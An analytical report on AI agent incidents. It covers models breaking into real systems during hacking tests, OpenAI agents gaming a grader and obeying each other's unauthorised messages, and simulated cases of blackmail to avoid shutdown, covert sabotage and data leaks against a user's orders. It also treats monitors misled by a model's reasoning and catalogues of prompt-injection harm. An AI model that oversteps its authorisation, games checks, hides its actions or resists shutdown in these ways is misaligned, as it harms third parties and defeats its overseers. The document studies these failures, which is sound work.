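In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about the internet, and they mistook the real systems they attacked for part of the exercise. The research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped on its own, which Anthropic thought was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

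A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two faults in the models, recklessness and "motivated reasoning". The second meant that the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them carry on. Anthropic still thought the design of the tests had contributed.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and in its reasoning Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as what the model believed. By September, Anthropic was instead describing the first fault as "biased reasoning", and it regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

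### Replaying the sessions

To check whether Mythos 5's written reasoning could be trusted, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated such a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of the time, and had usually described the results as part of the simulation.

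This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the fresh copies saw the results without the earlier statement that there was no internet. Someone who had been told that would mistake real systems for simulated ones, but a sensible person would start to doubt it as contrary evidence accumulated. Mythos 5 never checked systematically, and the replays suggest that an honest misunderstanding was not the whole explanation.

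In replays, the researchers cut the session off when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added clues that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped only when a line of tool output stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

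A reminder of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model continues with something mainly because it is already doing it. Instructions at the start of a task may therefore offer less protection than they seem to in a session of nearly two thousand actions.

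The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. Its reasoning had already described the website and its users as real, so more evidence that they were real made no difference, but evidence about permission did. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of the unaltered replays. This fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently responds to a lack of authorisation once someone points it out, but it almost never raised the question itself.

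The most reassuring finding in July was that the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the session from that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic may have based its hopeful conclusion about newer models on a lucky run.

### Asking the model, and looking inside it

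Anthropic also interrupted the recorded sessions to question Mythos 5. Just after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure had fallen to about 15% well before the model published the package, and was close to zero by the time it did, even though the evidence had not weakened.

The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that no operator would read its answer, compared with 13% without that assurance. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or cut back its actions. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief. They might not be lies either, because small changes in wording altered the answers, and a model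 may have no settled belief to report.

The third kind of evidence came from interpretability tools, including one that translates the numbers a model computes as it works into short descriptions in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Other descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These tools can produce false descriptions, though, and that phrase would also fit a model that was simply writing an argument for carrying on. Anthropic treats the results as weak support, which seems right. The replays are better evidence because they compare what the model does with and without a particular clue.

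Mythos 5's reasoning misled its readers at Anthropic and also one of the company's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the session's actions, because the talk of a simulation convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When the company removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor is also a language model, and it made much the same mistake as an assistant that believes a stranger's email.

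### The repeat tests

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding environment and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as harmful if the model took at least one severe action, such as planting malware, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, the rate of harmful runs was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

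These percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was pushing them towards it and nobody knows how often ordinary work involves an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This time it was correct, so the assumption is easier to excuse than it was on the real internet, where it was reckless.

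The differences between the models are more informative, since they all faced the same kind of scenario. The differences were similar in a second set of tests, which used ordinary programming tasks that the models couldn't complete without leaving their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 tried to leave in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These scenarios were also simulated, but the results suggest the behaviour isn't confined to hacking exercises.

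Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions. The first included some exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second left these out, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made models lazy. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, a copy of Mythos 5 given more training on impossible tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored about 4.1.

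### Whether this was misalignment

There is a good case for blaming the tests. Anthropic asked the models to attack, wrongly told them the network was closed and set no boundaries. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no working way to do so. When Anthropic replayed the research model's session with a working way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic also expects these behaviours to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its safeguards are switched on.

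The test set-up doesn't fully excuse the models, which would still be expected to notice signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found real users and went on to read their data. Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when it had concluded from the clues that its target might be real as when it hadn't. In the same simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as its successors, so some of the cause must lie in the model. An incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August also counts against blaming the set-up alone, because Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

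The two explanations are compatible, because a properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents and a more careful model would have prevented some of them. The case against the model is strongest for Mythos 5 and weakest for the early Opus 4.6, which could hardly have done more to stop except sit idle. (Sitting idle was, admittedly, an option.)

Misalignment can mean that a model acts recklessly or that it pursues a goal of its own. The behavior described so far is misalignment only in the first sense. Anthropic found no evidence of the second. It concluded that every model was still trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and it found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. Anthropic was investigating its own product, and its methods could have missed something, but the models' actions fit the finding. Mythos 5 went after an email account, a phone number and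 a package registry because it needed them for its plan, and nothing it is known to have done served any purpose other than capturing the flag.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July several OpenAI models, under test with reduced safeguards, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and access keys to the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents leaked some private test data by copying it into a public dataset. An unreleased research model carried out most of the other activity.

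The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check this, so the search gained them nothing.

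The OpenAI agents' behavior comes closer to a misaligned goal than anything in Anthropic's four cases. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models could solve the problems, but the agents were working out how to satisfy the grader. Some agents drifted away from their tasks altogether and began collecting access and passwords for the group, which some of them called a "swarm". That is harder to explain as their version of the assigned task than seeking a high score is.

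The agents had found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote that "authorization" had arrived and carried on. As in prompt injection, the model acted on an instruction from a party that had no right to give it, which can cause a breach even when all the agents involved belong to the same company. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the patterns of misalignment behind the incident, and is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

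Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often in METR's tests for METR to measure the model's abilities with confidence.

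An experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that learning to cheat in training contributes to such attacks. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 sets of tasks that models could cheat on, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the real incident, but OpenAI also found in its own records that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model.

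### Smaller actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers less dramatic cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required token or fee, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

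IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide through a form, falsely claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

Anthropic describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction, such as by searching an employee's computer for access keys after a failed login. These cases add to the evidence that models take overeager actions outside hacking exercises, but provide little evidence that models have goals of their own, since Haiku 4.5 had no apparent reason to take an interest in a murder inquiry. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

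### Simulated models with aims of their own

Nearly all the evidence for misaligned goals in the narrow sense comes from fictional scenarios that researchers wrote as tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in such scenarios to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic later traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said its newer models no longer behaved this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that explanation is right, the models may have been imitating the AI described in that text, though the blackmail would still harm a real user.

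In one simulation that Lynch and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 leaked a fictional founder's information while working on his laptop. The founder was closing down his company, and GPT-5.5 had helped him send investors a notice about their final payments. It then found records showing that the figure in the notice left out $35,000 paid to the founder himself, and it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to investors warning them not to rely on the notice.

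GPT-5.5, acting as an AI agent, took private data from the founder's computer and gave it to outsiders against his orders, although nobody had attacked it. Many people would sympathise with the agent, which is partly why the case is useful. It shows that a model can leak data by acting on its own judgement, without malice. But GPT-5.5 behaved inconsistently. In another run of the same scenario it refused to send the notice, and in a third it deleted the record of the payment when the founder asked. Lynch and colleagues class the disclosure as a model undermining its user on its own motivation. That description fits the run in which the disclosure happened, but it is hard to identify a single aim that GPT-5.5 pursued across the runs.

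In the scenario where a model disables part of an experiment it had objected to, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reasoned that the team would just restart the job if it cancelled it openly, and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It admitted the change only after a colleague asked it directly. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once. Several others often interfered but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

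Simulations like these can show that a model will repeatedly do something under some conditions. Hiding the change in 11 of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, a wide range but well above zero. That rate is for one scenario, which the researchers found by searching for failures and adjusted against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in real offices.

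In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference, but there were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might play along with a story that seems to call for a saboteur. The incidents with Mythos 5 also suggest that a model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to do harm, and will then do real harm when it is wrong.

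Simulations can also miss dangerous behavior. Anthropic audits its models in simulations before releasing them, but those audits gave no warning of anything as severe as Mythos 5's conduct on PyPI. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether it was real. Models in simulations have shown misaligned goals that nobody has clearly seen in a real breach, but not the recklessness that later appeared in several real breaches.

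Lynch and colleagues cite one real event as a warning sign. An agent running on OpenClaw, the program that the tampered Cline release installed, had submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A volunteer who maintains the library rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reconsider. This was certainly coercion, but the agent's task appears to have been to get the code accepted, which would make the attack another example of recklessness.

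### METR's judgement of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It gives several reasons, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm, and that severe unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.

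METR published its assessment of this argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

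The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Those conclusions are unflattering, which is some evidence that the veto did not soften them. METR had separately agreed in September to investigate the four break-ins, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

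A model too limited to cause a catastrophe can still read a stranger's database, as the four incidents showed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, on the grounds that the models' capabilities were limited. That argument weakens as models become more capable, unless the safeguards and training that METR found unconvincing improve at least as fast.

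## What the incident counts show

AI agents have caused breaches both with and without an attacker, and a few well-documented cases can't show which is more common. Several groups have collected and sorted hundreds or thousands of incidents. Two of these collections separate damage to real victims from researchers' demonstrations and record whether an attacker took part. Most of the damage in one collection involved no attacker, while slightly more than half of the damage in the other involved one.

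### Two catalogues of real damage

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's aim. AI models did most of the work, searching the web and then checking each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. The models corrected 76 records, could not confirm seven, and found two that the sources contradicted. One of those two involved a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause.

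The main analysis included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the team could reproduce the incident without training a model. These criteria excluded agents with malicious owners and failures of a vendor's own infrastructure. Of the 199 incidents included, 72 had harmed somebody in practice and 89 were researchers' demonstrations. The rest came from AI companies' own evaluations or from reports of attack campaigns.

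Prompt injection caused 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 cases of real harm. No attacker took part in 62 of the 72. The most common cause, with 23 cases, was acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. In another 21, the agent took a high-impact step that a person would have needed approval to take.

Two models from different companies labelled the causes, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then had a model relabel the 72 cases without seeing the original labels. In 66 of them, the new label matched the original on whether there was an attacker. Even if the other six had all been wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 cases would still have had none.

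The other catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), has more records and covers a longer period. The team started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record had to have a source the team had retrieved and a sentence quoted from it. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all. The team reports no measure of agreement because the second person could see the first one's labels.

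The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered it, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. Realised harm occurred in only five of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from flaws reported to vendors, compared with 179 of the 202 that came from observed attacks or from failures without an attacker.

The registry also includes records about driverless vehicles and cases where a person acted on an AI system's output. Excluding these leaves 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 of them with realised harm. The two catalogues can then be compared.

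| Cases of realised harm | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62 | 34 |
| Attack or misuse | 10 | 44 |
| Found through research or a reported flaw | not a separate group | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 81 |

Incidents without an attacker make up 86% of Wang and colleagues' catalogue and 42% of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Some of the difference comes from what each team counted as an attack. The registry puts "misuse" in the same class as attacks, while Wang and colleagues excluded agents with malicious owners. They also left ten attack campaigns out of their 72 incidents, though adding all ten would only lower the share without an attacker to 76%. Dates also contribute to the difference, because most of Wang and colleagues' incidents without an attacker were first reported in 2026, and the registry stopped in early September.

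The registry's 44 cases can include malicious software components, ordinary security flaws and criminals directing their own agents, so 44 is closer to an upper limit on prompt injections than a count of them. The catalogues differ on how much harm attackers cause by all these methods together, but in all of them, attacks demonstrated in published work very rarely have a recorded victim.

The counts also depend heavily on who publishes. Enkrypt AI itself says they track this rather than who gets attacked. The largest single source in the registry is Embrace The Red, the blog of Johann Rehberger, the researcher who found flaws in Copilot and Claude Code. It supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without those records, the proportion with realised harm would have been 31%, not 24%. Without the ten largest sources, it would have been 40%.

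### The ranking that puts prompt injection first

Prompt injection ranks first on the best-known list of these risks, but it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts alone. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published the third edition of this list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on August 4, 2026. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that security practitioners had again voted prompt injection the greatest risk.

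This was the first edition of OWASP's list to use incident data. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. A vote by hundreds of practitioners determined three-quarters of each ranking, and the data determined one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the data less weight because they did not want one noisy year of incidents to outweigh the practitioners' votes.

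OWASP attributes the low count to good defences. It writes that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and argues that the public count therefore understates the risk. Invicti, another security company, reports in its commentary *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP's document calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is reasonable. Vaccination can similarly keep deaths from a disease low, and the low number of deaths is not a good reason to stop vaccinating.

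Current models resist many attacks that once worked. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as offline simulations and ran five current models in them. In the simulation devoted to prompt injection, 11 of the 12 rebuilt attacks failed in every main run. Across incidents traced to planted instructions, the models did the reported harm in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 28% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of sessions. Every model caused harm more often in incidents without an attacker, in 20% to 31% of sessions.

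Not all of those failures are due to better models. Some of the original attacks relied on the product displaying an image in the agent's reply, which the first simulations didn't include because the reports left it out. When the attacker supplied a malicious tool or package, the models still did the reported harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, the highest rates for any cause.

Published demonstrations are evidence against the explanation that strong defences keep working attacks out of public databases. If defences were that strong, researchers should have few working attacks to publish. But planted instructions are the largest single cause in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, with 82 of 199 incidents, almost entirely because researchers keep demonstrating them on released products. Good defences also can't explain why prompt injection ranks first in one collection and outside the top ten in another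 within the same few months, because they should lower the count in both.

The sorting is a more likely reason, because OWASP's list mixes causes with consequences. An email that makes an assistant leak files is a prompt injection, but it also results in "sensitive information disclosure", which is second on the list. If the assistant had more access than it needed, the incident is also a case of "excessive agency", which is third. A vulnerability record that describes the leak but includes little about the email could easily end up under "sensitive information disclosure". The databases also contain many kinds of software flaw, so a category can have plenty of entries and still rank low.

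A shortage of attackers would also produce a low count of thefts, and few of the instructions planted on the open web are attempts at theft. To tell a shortage of attackers from strong defences, OWASP would need to know how many serious attempts companies had blocked, which a database of successful exploits doesn't record. OWASP's explanation is hard to refute because a high count would have been evidence that prompt injection was dangerous, while a low count is attributed to people working hard to stop it.

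Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, complicated the position when he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims could be true if companies were limiting the damage by restricting what a deceived agent can reach. In that case, the restrictions would be the defences that matter, and they would also prevent many accidents. Defences probably have some effect, but OWASP's data can't show how large it is, or that it explains most of the gap between the vote and the record.

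OWASP (2026) also describes its evidence as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Many entries in vulnerability databases, including the one for EchoLeak, record a flaw that somebody found and a company fixed, with no victim. A ranking based on flaws measures something different from the realised harm in the two catalogues, which may be the simplest reason to treat the list as informed advice about what to defend against.

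Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. The entry covers wrong answers that lead a person or another program to take a harmful action, as happened when an employee at Meta followed an agent's bad advice. The vote and the data largely agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. But OWASP applies that label whether the agent was manipulated or misread an ambiguous request, so the rise gives little indication of how many cases involved an attacker.

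### Collections with the answer built in

Some widely quoted counts can't be used to compare causes because their compilers counted only incidents with a cause they had chosen in advance. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) report 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They work for Cyera, which sells data security, and they recommend the kind of controls such companies provide.

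Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 raw records from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press and practitioners' own reports. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the records, and people then reviewed the results. This left 344 incidents relevant to businesses, including the 188 without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev don't say how many of the other 156 had an attacker, so the share of business incidents without one may not be 55%. The 156 could also include near misses or harm outside live systems.

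The best-supported finding is that the cases involved deleted data or code more often than exposed data or secrets. Between 65 and 69 cases involved deletion, depending on whether one uses the article's text or its chart, and about 20 involved exposure. In one deletion case, in April 2026, a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS deleted the live database and then the backups within seconds. One of the exposure cases, at the American repair company Sears Home Services, involved customer records from an AI support system in a database that anyone could open. A badly configured database can expose records whether or not the software that filled it uses AI.

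The article's categories add up to 218 incidents, 30 more than the total. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't say so. The mismatch makes small differences between the categories unreliable, but it doesn't undermine the broad pattern, since Wang and colleagues also found that lost data was the most common real harm, with 32 of 72 cases.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a jump in December. They attribute the jump to companies adopting coding agents that could act unattended. Wang and colleagues' catalogue shows a similar rise in incidents without an attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Wider permissions may well be responsible. But the number of agents in use also grew, as did journalists' interest in their mistakes. Either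 could raise the count even if no individual agent became more dangerous.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower still, listing 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted in ways that were clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 of them from its own tests of models and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each case for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived.

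In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five of these it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Ordinary monitoring could have caught all 44, because the agent never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The counts don't show how common such behaviour is, since METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting.

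Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference probably arose because Anthropic published more incidents in enough detail to use, rather than because its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model sorted about 1,600 incidents for the MIT incident tracker. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which relies on voluntary submissions. An earlier version of the tracker, the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, assigned 35% of incidents to "malicious actors" and 22% to failures and limitations of AI systems.

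However, most of these malicious actors were using AI against other people. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of their 426 incidents, and a criminal who clones a voice to deceive someone has not injected anything into the AI system. About half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The tracker is therefore good evidence that people use AI to cheat each other, but its headline percentages can't be used to estimate how many breaches come from planted instructions.

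### One incident, several causes

All these counts assign an incident to a cause, and most incidents have more than one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted a method from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes back from the pilot's error to the airline's practices. Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the other two at Harvard. Their framework looks for causes in three places, and the probable route to the tampered Cline release has at least one in each:

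- System factors are choices made in training and building the agent. Cline's developers pasted the titles of bug reports directly into the model's prompt.
- Contextual factors are the agent's task, tools and information. The attacker's title was one. Another was the shell, which an agent that sorts bug reports didn't need.
- Cognitive errors are failures to perceive, understand or decide correctly. If the reconstruction is right, Claude treated a bug report's title as an order and carried it out.

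Removing any one of these causes would probably have prevented the release. Wang and colleagues classify an incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision, which here would be the planted instruction. A team more interested in permissions could just as correctly count the same incident under excessive agency.

The choice of label also affects which remedy looks urgent. Counting incidents under "prompt injection" encourages companies to buy filters, while counting them under "excessive permissions" encourages them to remove shell access. Ezell and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and advise using whichever leads to a useful correction. This is good advice for an investigator, who can list every cause, but it doesn't help with a pie chart, which counts each incident under only one category.

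Experiments can test whether a reported cause mattered. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues built two versions of the situation that differed only in which database the program's tests used. In one, running the tests would wipe the live database, as the incident report suggested. In the other, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 where they used the temporary one.

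The shared database was therefore one cause, because removing it prevented the harm. Another was that the agent did not check which database the tests used, even though its instructions declared a freeze on changes. The models in the other half of the sessions may have checked.

For most real incidents, nobody outside the company can go this far, because the evidence is private. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, and details of the system and its tools. Public databases rarely contain any of this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026) notes that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents, and proposes what information such reports should contain. Until companies collect this information consistently, many labels will depend on the cause given in the first news story.

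### What never reaches a catalogue

Security researchers publish demonstrations as part of their job, and a new way to hijack a famous product attracts more attention than showing that an agent might delete the wrong folder. This inflates the share of prompt injection in any collection that counts demonstrations together with losses. Both catalogues separate the two, which removes most of this bias, but their counts of losses still depend on which losses people notice and report.

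When an AI agent deletes a database, the owner finds out within minutes and may post the whole conversation with the agent online. A theft through planted instructions is easy to miss, and even a victim who discovers the theft may never learn that an AI assistant sent the data. Halamish and Tokarev concede that their collection almost certainly undercounts incidents that leave no trace, and the same must be true of the other collections. This bias makes harm without an attacker look relatively more common than it is.

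Under-reporting of prompt injection would have to be very strong to reverse Wang and colleagues' result. Prompt injection would match the 62 cases without an attacker only if it had about 30 hidden cases for each known one, and if no cases without an attacker were hidden. But some of those are certainly hidden too. An employee whose agent deletes a few files and restores them from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Agents put screenshots from hundreds of organisations in public repositories before a security company noticed.

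Companies also have reasons to keep losses quiet, whatever caused them. The law may force them to report stolen personal data, which is how Meta's count of Instagram accounts became public, but a company that loses only its own database can often say nothing. Attacks on personal data should therefore be easier to find than accidents. This works against the first bias, though nobody has measured either one.

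AI laboratories distort the counts in a different way, because they search their own records for misbehaviour. Anthropic's review of its test transcripts found break-ins that none of the victims had reported. Most companies that use agents have neither a comparable archive nor a team to search one. The public record therefore covers what models do inside a few laboratories in much more detail than what they do elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 30 of the 199 incidents took place in AI companies' evaluation environments, more than in any other setting except coding.

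Laboratories also partly control what they disclose. The 44 cases grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Each company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, and each could remove private details. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusions. It also can't rule out that companies missed or never reported much more severe incidents.

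The registry records each campaign once, however many victims it has, so a wave of thefts affecting thousands of accounts would count the same as one lost database. Even a complete list would not show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble. Kumar and colleagues give this warning about their own counts. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest, and the warning makes their data less useful for selling those products.

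### How many attacks it would take

Nobody has published the rates, so the following calculation uses assumed inputs to illustrate what they would have to be for planted instructions to do harm as often as overeager agents do.

Suppose that overeager actions cause harm in one session out of every 10,000, and that 5.83% of attacks with planted instructions succeed, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol under automatic review in the Trajectory Labs test. If every successful attack causes harm, the two causes do harm equally often when about 0.17% of sessions, or roughly one in 580, contain one such attack (0.0001 ÷ 0.0583 ≈ 0.0017).

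With a success rate of 0.09%, the average in the same test for Anthropic's latest models without approvals or an automated check, the break-even point rises to about 11%. One session in nine would have to meet an attack. The result is just as sensitive to the assumed rate of overeager harm:

| Overeager harm | Break-even if 5.83% of attacks succeed | Break-even if 0.09% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 100,000 | 0.017% of sessions attacked | 1.1% |
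| 1 session in 10,000 | 0.17% | 11% |
| 1 session in 1,000 | 1.7% | Not reachable |

In the last case, planted instructions would do less harm than overeager actions even if every session met an attack.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, because Anthropic's data on flagged sessions don't give a rate for all sessions. The success rates were measured, but only on one fixed set of test attacks, and real attackers may do better or worse. The 0.09% is also based on very few successes, so a few more would change the break-even point a lot.

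The share of sessions that meet an attack is the least known figure. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, an agent that opened pages at random would have to read more than 200 in a session to have a 0.17% chance of meeting planted instructions. But agents don't open pages at random, and many also read email and bug reports. An average across agents would be a poor guide, because one that sorts public bug reports for a popular project might pass the break-even point in a bad week, while one that edits a private spreadsheet might never meet an attack.

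The calculation also leaves out severity. It counts a deleted branch that a colleague can restore in five minutes and a stolen customer database as one harm each. If the average successful attack were ten times as damaging as the average overeager action, attacks would match the total damage from overeager actions at a tenth of the break-even share, or 0.017% of sessions in the first example. Attacks are not necessarily more damaging, even though a thief chooses what to take. PocketOS lost its live database and its backups to an agent that nobody had attacked.
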